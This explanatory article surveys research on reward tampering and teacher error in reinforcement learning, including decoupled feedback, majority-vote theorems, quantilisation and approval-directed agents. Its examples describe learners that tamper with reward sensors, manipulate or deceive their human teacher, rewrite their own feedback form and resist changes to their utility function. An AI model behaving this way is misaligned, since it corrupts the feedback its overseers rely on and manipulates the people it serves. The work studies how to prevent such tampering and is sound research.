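# Learning from a fallible teacher asked about counterfactual situations

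## The learner, the teacher and two ways feedback goes wrong

In machine learning, feedback is information about how good a system's behaviour is, which a training algorithm uses to change that behaviour. The system in training is the *learner*, and the person or program whose answers supply the feedback is the *teacher*. Usually the teacher judges what the learner has just done or the situation it is in now. AI safety researchers have also studied setups in which the teacher judges a place the learner has not visited, an action it did not take, or a made-up situation. These cases are called counterfactual because they differ from the actual one.

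The motive for this work is that the learner and teacher share a world. A learner with enough influence over its surroundings can raise the score for its current situation by improving the situation, but also by damaging a sensor, taking over the channel that carries the score, or persuading the teacher to give a higher one. The teacher's answers about a different situation can be harder to influence in these ways. But the teacher may be wrong about either situation, and a learner that fits the teacher's answers perfectly also fits the mistakes.

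### States, actions and rewards

Much of the research uses *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a learner finds out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. A *state* is the learner's situation at a given moment, such as an arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. An *action* is something the learner can do in that state, such as moving a piece, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. *Reward* is a number the learner receives in each state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives the examples of a chess program that receives −1, 0 or 1 at the end of a game, depending on who won, and a self-driving car that gains reward for reaching its destination and loses some for breaking traffic rules.

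T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s) is the reward in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π selects action a in state s. Training looks for the π with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task). Nothing in this definition represents what the designers want, so they have to put it into R. In a working machine, R is the output of a computer program, a sensor or a person with a button, all of which are part of the world that the learner's actions affect. Everitt and Hutter say that a learner has an *incentive* for some behaviour when the behaviour contributes to the objective the learner optimises, whether or not the learner has wishes or intentions.

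### The bridge and the video

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, imagines designers who teach a system to build bridges by showing it examples. They train a large neural network to distinguish successful bridge-building from everything else, and use its output to steer the system. Because the network classifies camera images, a screen in front of the camera playing a video of a finished bridge produces the same favourable output as a real bridge.

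The designers can add the trick to the training data by filming a television set that shows a bridge and labeling the recording as a failure. This deals with television sets but not with tricks that nobody thought of, and more of those will appear if the rest of the system keeps learning while the network stays the same. Demski compares the patch to giving a reinforcement learner a large penalty for meddling with its reward circuits, which also requires the designers to know in advance everything they need to punish.

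*Corruption* is a difference between the feedback the learner should receive and the feedback it observes. *Tampering* is behaviour by the learner that causes corruption, such as playing the video or manipulating the teacher.

Suppose instead that the system builds a real bridge with a crack in one pier below the waterline. An engineer looks at it from the bank, notices nothing wrong and labels it a success. The camera works, the label reaches the system unaltered, and nobody has pressured the engineer, so sealing the camera would not have helped. The label is a *teacher error*, meaning an answer that the teacher gives sincerely and without interference, but that is false or not what the teacher would want if better informed.

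### Why the two failures run together

The literature often puts both failures under one heading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats scoring programs with bugs or misjudgements, deceived supervisors and hijacked channels all as reward corruption. In one of its examples, a house robot stands in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor. In another, a learner that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016 circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The grouping makes sense because in all these cases the learner observes more reward than it should, and a learner that maximises observed reward will pursue the excess reward whatever produced it.

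The cause also matters when choosing a remedy. Everitt and colleagues' positive results assume that only a limited number of states distort the feedback. That assumption suits a broken sensor, whose errors depend on where the learner is rather than on what the reports are about. For a supervisor who is irrational or who misjudges cases, they write that different assumptions would probably work better. For example, an engineer who cannot see below the waterline will approve the cracked bridge no matter where the learner is when it asks.

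Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, define corruption differently, as the gap between the feedback the user gives and the feedback the learner observes. By this definition, the engineer's mistaken label is not corrupted, because it reaches the learner unchanged. Their feedback is *approval*, a judgement of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. Their theoretical results separately assume that the user knows the environment well enough to approve of the right actions, and their experiments use a synthetic approval signal constructed to meet this condition. Their results on tampering therefore assume a teacher who does not make mistakes.

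A teacher's feedback can be sincere even when the learner has tampered with it, so sincerity alone does not distinguish tampering from teacher error. Uesato and colleagues describe an automated personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is and optimises his answer. Over time the assistant may change the user's preferences until they are easy to satisfy, for instance by making him more disposed to give high ratings. The user's ratings are then sincere, but this is still tampering because the assistant's behaviour caused them. A better test is what the teacher would have answered if the learner had left the teacher, the sensor and the channel alone. If that answer would still have been wrong, the fault is teacher error.

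Some cases involve both a sincere mistake and tampering. Everitt and Hutter describe a small grid world in which the learner does not know at the start whether its user values diamonds and rocks at +1 or −1 each. It can visit an expert, who reports the true values, or a fool, who is happy with anything and reports +1 for both. A learner that takes feedback at face value will usually collect more reward by asking the fool and then carrying everything it can find to the goal. The fool's answer is a sincere mistake that the learner did not induce, but going to him because his answer leads to more reward is tampering. A learner without that incentive can still come across the fool by accident, so Everitt and Hutter add that designers should make correct feedback considerably more likely than incorrect feedback.

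### Easy and hard wireheading

*Wireheading* is an older name for a learner seizing control of its own reward. The image comes from experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode. The rats kept pressing it until they forgot to eat and sleep. Demski divides the problem of wireheading in two.

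The easy problem of wireheading concerns the reward mechanism. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive and takes the actions with the highest prediction. If breaking into the mechanism would produce more reward than doing the task, its prediction is higher for breaking in. In another version of Everitt and Hutter's grid, two numbers stored on tiles set the reward for each diamond and each rock in the goal area. They start at the values the user wants, +1 and −1, and each flips sign when the learner steps on its tile. With one diamond and three rocks on the grid, the learner can earn at most 1 per step by doing the task as intended, but 4 by stepping on the rock tile and bringing all four objects to the goal area.

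*Observation-utility agents* avoid this. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. An observation-utility agent judges every plan by its current utility function, whereas a standard learner judges plans by the reward it predicts the mechanism will put out later. In the grid, flipping the tile and bringing in everything has a value of 1 − 3 = −2 under the current numbers, less than fetching the diamond alone. Let θ be the pair of numbers on the tiles. At time t, a standard learner maximises the sum of R(s; θ) using θ as it will be at each later step. An observation-utility agent maximises the same sum using θ as it is at time t, so it gains nothing by changing θ.

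Planning ahead is not enough to get this effect. Many learners plan with a model of reward built from past rewards. Everitt and Hutter point out that if such a learner walks over the tiles by accident just a few times, its model will correctly predict that walking over them gives reward.

Present utility functions cause a separate problem when the user wants to change them. A learner that foresees a change in its utility function also foresees that its later actions will serve other ends, so it has an incentive to prevent the change. Everitt and Hutter imagine a grid in which the expert and the fool chase the learner to deliver their feedback. The learner runs from both until one catches it, and then flees only from the other. The learner loses this incentive if it plans as though its utility function would never change, but then it also has no reason to protect the function, and it will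 step on the tiles whenever they lie on the shortest path.

The hard problem of wireheading is that a learner can manipulate the human whose judgement defines its goal, without tampering with any circuits. Designers who cannot write down what they want may let the utility function refer to a person's wishes. The function then needs a measure of how much the person likes a plan, and Demski argues that this measure is usually open to manipulation. In one of Everitt and Hutter's invented cases, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy great comfort in the afterlife. The user then asks for rocks, and the robot's reward model records this as a preference. Another case, which they mark as possibly real, is a social network that optimises for "likes" and gradually wears down a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes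 whatever it serves.

Everitt and Hutter did this work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, using their own terms, which the DeepMind side later matched to Demski's. *Reward function tampering* is Demski's easy problem, *feedback tampering* is the hard one, and "current-RF optimization" (RF for reward function) corresponds to the observation-utility agent. Their third category, tampering with the input to the reward function, matches neither of Demski's problems, and the video belongs in this category.

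| What happens to the bridge system | Failure | Name |
|---|---|---|
| It rewrites the program that scores bridges | Tampering | Reward function tampering; easy wireheading |
| It persuades the engineer that a heap of girders is a bridge | Tampering | Feedback tampering; hard wireheading |
| It plays a video of a bridge to its own camera | Tampering | Input tampering |
| The engineer overlooks a crack in a real bridge | Teacher error | None of the above |

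The video can fool an observation-utility agent as easily as it can fool a standard learner. If the agent's utility function reads camera images, it will rate the images from the video highly without any change to the function. Demski next applies the classifier to the learner's internal model of the physical world. A plan to put up a screen then fails because the modelled world contains no bridge.

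### What a question can be about

Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to keep protecting it as learners become more capable. For much the same reason, Uesato and colleagues separate a system's capability to tamper from its incentives to do so. A system that is harmless because it is weak may start tampering when it becomes stronger. Changing what the teacher judges targets the incentive to tamper.

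A *query* is the state, action or described situation that the teacher judges. In standard reinforcement learning, the query is the present state, so the bridge system learns the score for having a screen in front of its camera only while the screen is there, when the score is least trustworthy.

The learner can also ask about another state or action, and the teacher's answer is then called *decoupled feedback*. For example, while its camera is clear, the bridge system could ask the engineer to judge a state in which a screen covers the lens, or the act of putting one up, so that she would be assessing the screen rather than the picture on it.

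The query can also describe a *counterfactual world*, an imagined world specified well enough for the teacher to judge it. Demski suggests made-up cases of bridge-building in worlds where no people are around to evaluate bridges. He is concerned that, even after the move from camera images to a model of the world, the training labels fit equally well the hypothesis that a bridge is whatever people recorded as one.

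The engineer who missed the crack could miss it in any of these settings, including one she was only asked to imagine. Which of the two failures, tampering or teacher error, does each kind of query remove?

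## Feedback about states other than the current one

Everitt and colleagues worked out when decoupled feedback about other states is enough for a learner to recover the true rewards, and why feedback about only the current state usually is not.

### True reward and observed reward

Their model is a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard formal description of a reinforcement learning task, with one reward for each state. The corrupt version has two. The *true reward* Ṙ(s) stands for what the designers want, and the *observed reward* R̂(s) is the number the learner receives. A *corruption function* C turns one into the other:

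R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)), with all rewards between 0 and 1.

For the house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, C turns any true reward in the shower into 1 and leaves the reward in the kitchen unchanged. A learner can reduce the effect of ordinary sensor noise by returning to the same state many times and averaging the readings. Averaging doesn't help here, because the robot gets a 1 every time it returns to the shower.

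The model measures performance by *regret*, the amount of true reward a learner misses compared with a policy chosen in full knowledge of the world. If Gₜ(π) is the expected total of true reward that policy π collects up to time t, then

Reg(π) = max over π′ of [Gₜ(π′) − Gₜ(π)].

The learner knows only a class of worlds it might be in. Its *worst-case regret* is the largest regret it would have in any of them.

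### Mirror-image worlds

If the designers assume nothing about the corruption, every learner does badly. Imagine a robot that spends each of 100 steps in either the kitchen or the shower and observes a reward of 1 in both. In one possible world, the kitchen is truly worth 1 and the shower 0, and the wet sensor explains the reading in the shower. In another, the kitchen is worth 0, the shower is worth 1, and the fault is in the kitchen. The robot's observations are the same in both worlds, so its behaviour is too. If it spends 60 steps in the kitchen, it earns 60 in the first world and 40 in the second. A policy that knew the world would earn 100 in either, so the robot's worst-case regret is 60. Splitting its time evenly lowers this to 50, and no policy can do better.

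Everitt and colleagues carry out this construction for any world. The mirror image has true reward Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and corruption function C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x). The second change cancels the first, so the observed reward is the same:

C⁻ₛ(1 − Ṙ(s)) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s).

Over t steps, any policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after Wolpert and Macready's results on optimisation.

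The proof requires the class to contain every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, which leaves no connection between what the learner observes and what is true. Everitt and colleagues therefore restrict corruption. The designers may be able to guarantee that some *safe* states, such as the laboratory where they built the learner, have no corruption. At most q of the remaining, *risky* states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also considered limiting the gap between true and observed reward instead, but in their shower and boat race examples, high observed reward comes with little or no true reward, so the gap exceeds any small limit.

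### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

A natural response is to build a learner whose goal is true reward rather than observed reward. Everitt and colleagues compare two idealised learners that start with a prior probability for every possible world and update these probabilities as observations arrive. The *RL agent* maximises expected observed reward. The *CR agent* (for "corrupt reward") maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it. If the CR agent has learned that a state's high observed reward is probably false, it stays away from that state.

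Their Theorem 16 shows that both can still have nearly the worst possible regret, even in an easy environment where the learner can reach every state and stay wherever it likes, and where good states are plentiful. The proof swaps the true rewards of two states. Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the CR agent settles in the one that looks best given its prior, say the state with an observed reward of 1. The agent would observe the same ten rewards in a world where that state is truly worth 0.1, the state observed as 0.1 is truly worth 1, and the other eight observations are correct. Only two states are corrupt in this world, but the agent behaves as before and loses 0.9 per step for as long as it runs. With n risky states, the long-run loss per step is 1 − 1/n.

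This is a worst-case result. A CR agent whose prior makes such a swap unlikely will do well in most of the worlds it considers possible. The worst case still matters because which states are corrupt is related to what the learner prefers. In the shower and the boat race, the corrupt states were the ones the learner chose.

A small experiment in the same paper tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one goal tile was truly worth 0.9. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.923 and a true reward of 0.009. With four goal tiles, its average true reward was still 0.009, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile.

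Everitt and colleagues attribute the problem to each state being *self-observing*, meaning that the learner gets information about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the sensor there is faulty, the learner has no readings from other states to check it against.

### Decoupled reinforcement learning

In *decoupled reinforcement learning*, a learner in state s receives a pair ⟨s′, R̂ₛ(s′)⟩, where s′ is a randomly chosen state that may differ from s, and R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward for s′ as observed from s. If the learner cannot observe the reward of s′ from s, this reading is blank, written #. Corruption is a mismatch between R̂ₛ(s′) and the true reward Ṙ(s′). Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which every reading is blank except the one for the current state.

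Everitt and colleagues fit three existing proposals into this definition. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner watches an expert act and infers what the expert values. If the expert chooses action a over a′, the states that follow a must be worth at least as much to her as those that follow a′, so her choice is evidence about states that neither of them is in yet. In *learning values from stories*, a proposal by Riedl and Harrison, the learner picks up values from novels, news reports and fairy tales, which can describe almost any state. In one version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a person occasionally gives a careful evaluation of a particular situation. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

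Two states, s₁ and s₂, are enough to show the difference. Each has a reward of 0 or 1, and the learner knows that at most one state is corrupt. The pairs below give the reward of s₁ first, then that of s₂.

| Learner | Readings in s₁ | Readings in s₂ | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Standard | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

The decoupled learner gets the same pair in both states. The pair could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, and the learner knows that at least one is not. The standard learner has one reading for each state. It can rule out (1, 0), which would make both readings false, but either reading could be false on its own.

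The decoupled learner succeeds here partly because its readings agree. If it had observed (0, 1) in s₁ and (1, 1) in s₂, it would know that one of the states was corrupt but not which one, and the reward of s₁ would remain unknown. It would need readings from more states to settle the disagreement.

### The majority vote

Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 19 that a learner can find every true reward in a finite expected time if each state s′ meets at least one of two conditions:

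- the learner can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state;
- the learner can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states, where at most q states are corrupt.

A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. Without one, the learner takes a majority vote among 2q + 1 readings. At most q of them are wrong, so at least q + 1 give the true reward, which is a majority. The learner only has to visit enough states and wait in each until the relevant query comes up.

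In the proof, the learner wanders at random, and the expected time is at most 4D|A|²ᴰ|S|³, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D the longest expected travel time between two states by the quickest route. For a five-by-five grid with five actions and D = 8, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A sensible search would be far quicker, but the theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning.

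Under the same two conditions, the regret per step of the CR agent from Theorem 16 approaches zero over time. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues compare the agent with a policy that first explores to learn the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, an existing algorithm whose regret with known rewards grows roughly as the square root of time. The CR agent minimises regret averaged over its prior, so its average cannot exceed that policy's. But it eventually would if the agent's regret kept growing in proportion to time in even one world it considered possible. The agent failed in the earlier result because it lacked readings that it could compare.

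The three proposals meet the conditions to different degrees. The learner may be able to hear stories in many states. In one corrupt state it might hear only stories that praise that state, but the stories it hears elsewhere would outweigh them. Careful evaluations can take place in the laboratory, which gives the learner a safe state to ask from. Standard reinforcement learning meets the conditions only when there is no corruption, because each state has a single observation point.

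Watching a person act is a borderline case, because her actions are evidence mainly about states within easy reach. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with *cooperative* inverse reinforcement learning, in which learner and human act in the same environment. Their example again has two states. The learner can move to either state or let the human's action influence where they go next. Whenever it lets her action count in s₂, it sees her choose the action that favours s₂. She could prefer s₂, or she could prefer s₁ while a fault in s₂ makes the learner misread her action. Both explanations predict the same observations under the example's transition probabilities. Visiting s₁ doesn't help, because her actions there don't affect where they go and so reveal nothing about her preference. A learner that considers corruption unlikely will stay in s₂ forever. Everitt and colleagues add that an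 example must be much more contrived to trap this learner than a standard one, so the method may be less vulnerable in practice.

### Seven places to ask the same engineer

The vote works only if corruption depends on where the learner is when it asks, and Everitt and colleagues do not claim that human misjudgement does. If the engineer herself is wrong and gives the same wrong answer wherever the learner asks, the vote will not correct her.

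Suppose the learner asks the engineer about the bridge with a crack below the waterline, whose true reward is 0. The learner can ask from seven places, at most three of which have faulty equipment. Since 7 is greater than 2 × 3, the theorem applies as long as the engineer is right.

| What is wrong | Answers at the seven places | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three sensors stuck at 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (correct) |
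| The engineer believes the bridge is sound | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| The engineer believes the bridge is sound, and three sensors are stuck at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 (wrong) |

With three faulty sensors, the majority answer is still correct. A single mistaken belief makes all seven answers wrong, because the engineer holds it in every place. In the last row, the only correct answers are the three that come from broken equipment. Everitt and colleagues mention a refinement in which the learner identifies and excludes corrupt states, but here it would discard those three answers.

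In the theorem's terms, the engineer's mistake makes all seven places corrupt for this query, so q is 7 and the learner would need more than 14 places. But if it asks her from 15 places, it gets 15 wrong answers and q is 15. Everitt and colleagues note that the No Free Lunch theorem carries over to decoupled feedback for a similar reason: without further assumptions, a learner can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way. An error in the teacher's mind corrupts every state in the same way for each query it affects.

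A safe state doesn't solve this either. In the laboratory the engineer's answer arrives unaltered, but she still thinks the bridge is sound. She might answer more accurately there if she had time to study the plans or send a diver to inspect the pier, but the improvement would come from the better information, which would help her just as much at the bridge.

Tampering with the teacher defeats the vote in the same way. If the bridge system persuades the engineer, during one conversation on the river bank, that a heap of girders is a bridge, she will repeat this wherever it asks her later. Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed corruption function and list corruption that the learner's actions can change as an open question. Queries about other states therefore protect against local tampering, such as placing a screen in front of one camera, but not against tampering that alters the teacher.

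More voters help only if their mistakes differ. If seven engineers each misjudged one bridge in five, independently, a majority of them would be wrong about 3 percent of the time. If all seven inspected each bridge from the same bank and missed the same cracks, the majority would still be wrong about one bridge in five. Everitt and colleagues suggest drawing on several kinds of evidence, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. They say this may help manage errors other than sensory ones. But stories can share a bias, and an expert can have a habit of choosing badly that a learner may be unable to tell from a preference.

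Later work on corrupt rewards limits the share of bad readings rather than the number of bad states. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary arbitrarily alter a portion of the reward data. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows corruption in the learner's observations of its state, which Everitt and colleagues had assumed to be accurate. It uses Huber's contamination model, a standard statistical model in which each observation has a small fixed chance of coming from an arbitrary source. Most readings are then good, so collecting more helps. The engineer's mistake doesn't fit this model either, since she gives the same wrong answer every time anyone asks about the cracked bridge.

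### Choosing at random among good-looking states

For misjudgements, Everitt and colleagues refer back to methods for ordinary, undecoupled reward, where the source of the corruption makes no difference. Their main example is Jessica Taylor's idea of *quantilisation*. The learner picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ and stays there, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward.

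If good states are plentiful in the sense of Theorem 16, at least (1 − δ)|S| states pass the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)|S|), and any other pick earns a true reward of at least δ. With the best choice of threshold, δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), the long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06, whereas the RL and CR agents can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions.

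The grid experiment gave mixed results. With four goal tiles and a threshold of δ = 0.8, the quantilising learner averaged a true reward of 0.765, against 0.009 for Q-learning. With one goal tile, it averaged only 0.049 at the same threshold and 0.378 at a threshold of 0.2. The guarantee doesn't cover this grid, because most of its tiles are worth only 0.1. Results varied widely between runs, because a learner that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays on it.

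For the engineer, q is the number of designs she wrongly rates highly. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 designs that pass the threshold have hidden cracks. A random choice among the 1,000 yields a cracked bridge 1 percent of the time, while a learner that maximises her rating builds one every time if a cracked design scores highest. If she misses the cracks in a whole style of pier, and 600 of the 1,000 designs are cracked, the random choice fails 60 percent of the time. Quantilisation reduces the damage from rare mistakes, but it doesn't help the learner identify which of the engineer's judgements are mistaken.

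### Does the learner have a reason to corrupt the data?

The majority-vote theorem concerns what a learner can work out from its data, but a learner might score better by its own objective if it corrupted that data. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), later superseded by their work on reward tampering, examines this possibility for systems with a *reward predictor*, a component that learns from human-supplied data how to score situations while the rest of the system tries to earn high scores. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that hands control of its water, traffic and budget to a program called AIgov, which learns what residents want from a web form. AIgov discovers that it can fill in the form itself as often as it likes, and soon uses it to approve everything it does, including filling in the form.

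Everitt and Hutter distinguish *direct* and *indirect* incentives to corrupt data. A learner has a direct incentive if it prefers to corrupt data because the false data will lead the predictor to give higher scores. Any other reason for preferring behaviour that corrupts data is an indirect incentive. The main danger of indirect incentives is that the corruption reinforces itself. For example, an action a′ might, as a side effect, record in the data that taking a′ again is worth 1. A learner that takes a′ once by accident will then have reason to repeat it indefinitely, even if it never planned to mislead the predictor.

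Decoupled data can break this loop. If the data already give a reward of 0 for taking a′, the learner has a reason not to try it. If they also give low rewards to many histories that include a′ and good rewards to many that avoid it, the learner may stop taking a′ after a first accident. Everitt and Hutter add that one can always define a more corrupting action a″, which overwrites enough of the earlier data to restart the loop.

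They consider the direct incentive harder to remove. A learner may accept low scores for a while if enough false data will eventually make the predictor give it high ones. Making the predictor learn more slowly would prolong the period of low scores, but it would also slow down the human's corrections. Decoupled data also doesn't help if the learner maximises the predictor's output signal itself, because it can replace that output with a higher number whatever the predictor has learned about the badness of hacking. To avoid this, the learner has to judge its plans by its current reward function, as an observation-utility agent does.

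One way to remove the direct incentive is to make the predictor part of a single Bayesian reasoner, which assigns probabilities to what the true reward might be. Such a reasoner cannot expect its beliefs to shift in a direction it has chosen. If it plans to forge a favourable report, it already expects to see one, so seeing it does not change its beliefs. But it may still prefer a corrupt state it has come across, because it cannot distinguish a valuable state from a faulty sensor using reward readings alone. It needs decoupled data for the same reason as the CR agent.

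The learner also needs a rule for how likely each piece of data is under each possible true reward. In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter point out that the learner can't learn this rule from data, because it never observes the true reward, so the designers have to supply it. If they assume that the user acts more or less rationally, the rule will not describe data that the learner has tampered with.

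A learner can tamper with its feedback by choosing what to ask. In another example from Everitt and Hutter (2018), a robot that makes paperclips more easily than pencils asks its supervisor a question worded so that she will very likely answer "paperclips". They say that a more intelligent predictor would ignore the reply, since only one answer was plausible whatever she wanted. The 2017 definition of decoupled reinforcement learning avoids the problem by drawing queries at random, but then the learner can't choose to ask about the cases it most needs to understand.

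Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich decoupled data must be to remove either incentive. Their example with a′ assumes that data are accurate unless the learner has corrupted them, so the rating of 0 that protects against a′ has to come from a teacher who knows that a′ is harmful. If she mistakes a′ for a routine software update and rates it 0.9, the decoupled data will count in favor of a′ before the learner has tried it.

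## Feedback on actions the learner did not take

A learner can also stay in its current state and ask about the actions available there, including ones it never takes. The idea goes back to 2014, when AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* as an alternative to systems that pursue goals.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its teacher would rate each available action if the teacher thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed chess program looks for the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one looks for the move its teacher would rate highest, even if it can find a stronger one.

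Because the teacher's rating already covers long-term consequences, the learner doesn't need to add up future ratings, which removes one motive for tampering. Suppose the bridge system could spend today flattering the engineer so that she rates all its work more generously tomorrow. A learner that maximises its total score for the week has a reason to flatter her, because tomorrow's extra points count towards that total. An approval-directed learner compares only today's ratings, so it flatters her only if she would rate flattery above laying girders.

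The short horizon doesn't protect against an action that changes its own rating, such as a message that hypnotises the engineer as she reads it. To address this, Christiano proposed having the teacher also rate actions that the learner does not choose. In his example, action X makes the teacher raise every rating by 0.2, but the teacher always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X under the same conditions. If the learner compares the rating X gets after X is taken with the rating Y gets after Y is taken, it will choose X, which comes out 0.1 ahead. If it compares ratings given under the same conditions, it will choose Y, whether or not the teacher has raised his ratings.

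The teacher can still make mistakes. Christiano noted that a teacher may rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent maximising his ratings might find such actions. Even a teacher who knows the right answer can mislead the learner by using a poor scale. Christiano imagines a learner deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, while its teacher knows whether the bridge will hold. If the teacher always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the learner crosses. If the teacher instead gave −200 for driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating would fall to about −1 and the learner would not cross.

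### A substitute for the teacher

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Byrnes reconsidered whether anyone could build such an agent. IDA (Iterated Distillation and Amplification) is Christiano's programme for training approval-directed agents by making teacher and learner more capable together. Byrnes has never expected its algorithms to work very well, but he thinks the underlying idea may be workable without them. He follows Demski in treating the approval-directed agent as a counterpart to the observation-utility agent, with the teacher in place of the utility function. It judges a plan to brainwash its teacher by what the teacher would think of the plan before being brainwashed.

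Byrnes takes two obstacles from Demski. First, no person can inspect all the learner's plans, because there are too many and people can't read the internal model in which the learner expresses them. Byrnes estimates that a person going about the day considers several plans per second, so a useful amount of AI labour would need billions or trillions of judgements. The learner therefore needs a trained substitute for the teacher, and the substitute's verdicts may differ from the teacher's. Second, the substitute is limited by what the teacher knows. A system inventing nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, and the teacher would not know what it meant.

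Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that the arrangement is possible. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, because as soon as he considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", a hypothesised part of the brain's innate reward system. He adds in a footnote that Alex's reaction depends on what he believes Hugh values, which may differ from what Hugh values. Byrnes offers no plan for building an AI system this way and says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to one.

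Some replies questioned how much the analogy proves. One commenter suggested that the ablest people go into mathematics, where others can check their work, instead of philosophy or long-term strategy. If depending on others' judgement makes people less useful too, their example doesn't show that the second obstacle can be overcome. Another question was what would correct imagined approval that had drifted from what is good. Byrnes answered that he needs only a few people who sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will find out, because he can then study how a brain does it. Another reply suggested a simpler explanation for Alex's restraint, that Hugh would turn against him if the truth came out. It also proposed rewarding an AI system for explanations that a simulated person understands well enough to repeat the experiments.

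### Choosing the action and the query separately

Uesato and colleagues had already turned approval direction into working algorithms in 2020. Their formal model is a *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*, in which each step runs as follows:

1. In state s, the learner takes an action a and submits a query k, which names an action.
2. The teacher's true feedback is δ(s, k), her approval of k in state s.
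3. The action a leads to a new state s′.
4. The learner observes c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

The corruption depends on the next state, s′, so an action can corrupt the feedback that arrives right after it. In ordinary approval learning, the query is always the action just taken, k = a, so the learner gets feedback on tampering only when it has just tampered. The teacher could avoid this by rating each proposed action before the learner carries it out, but then the learner would have to wait for her at every step.

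*Decoupled approval* achieves a similar effect without the wait. The learner draws two actions, a and k, independently from the same policy, carries out a, and learns only from the rating of k. Uesato and colleagues query the teacher about the current state instead of a random one, as in Everitt and colleagues' scheme, which concentrates the teacher's effort on situations the learner meets.

Their results assume *additive, query-independent* corruption, c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′), where c(s′) is a fixed amount for each state. A button that adds ten points to any score has this form.

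Suppose a learner has two actions, "work" and "tamper", and chooses each half the time. The teacher rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next.

| Action taken | Query | True approval | Added by tampering | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 | 10 |

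An ordinary learner sees only the first and last rows, so it compares 1 for work with 10 for tampering. A decoupled learner sees all four rows equally often. Its ratings average (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for work and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for tampering, so work is ahead by 1, as in the teacher's own ratings. If the learner tampered 90 percent of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9, and work would still be ahead by 1.

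### The proof

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the numerical parameters θ of a policy so that highly rated actions become more likely. The decoupled version makes this change after each step:

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)

Here d̃ is the observed feedback, α sets the step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely. Replacing k with the action taken gives the standard algorithm.

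Proposition 7 in Uesato and colleagues' paper is that, with additive, query-independent corruption, the average update equals the one the learner would have made from uncorrupted approval. The proof splits the average into two parts:

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

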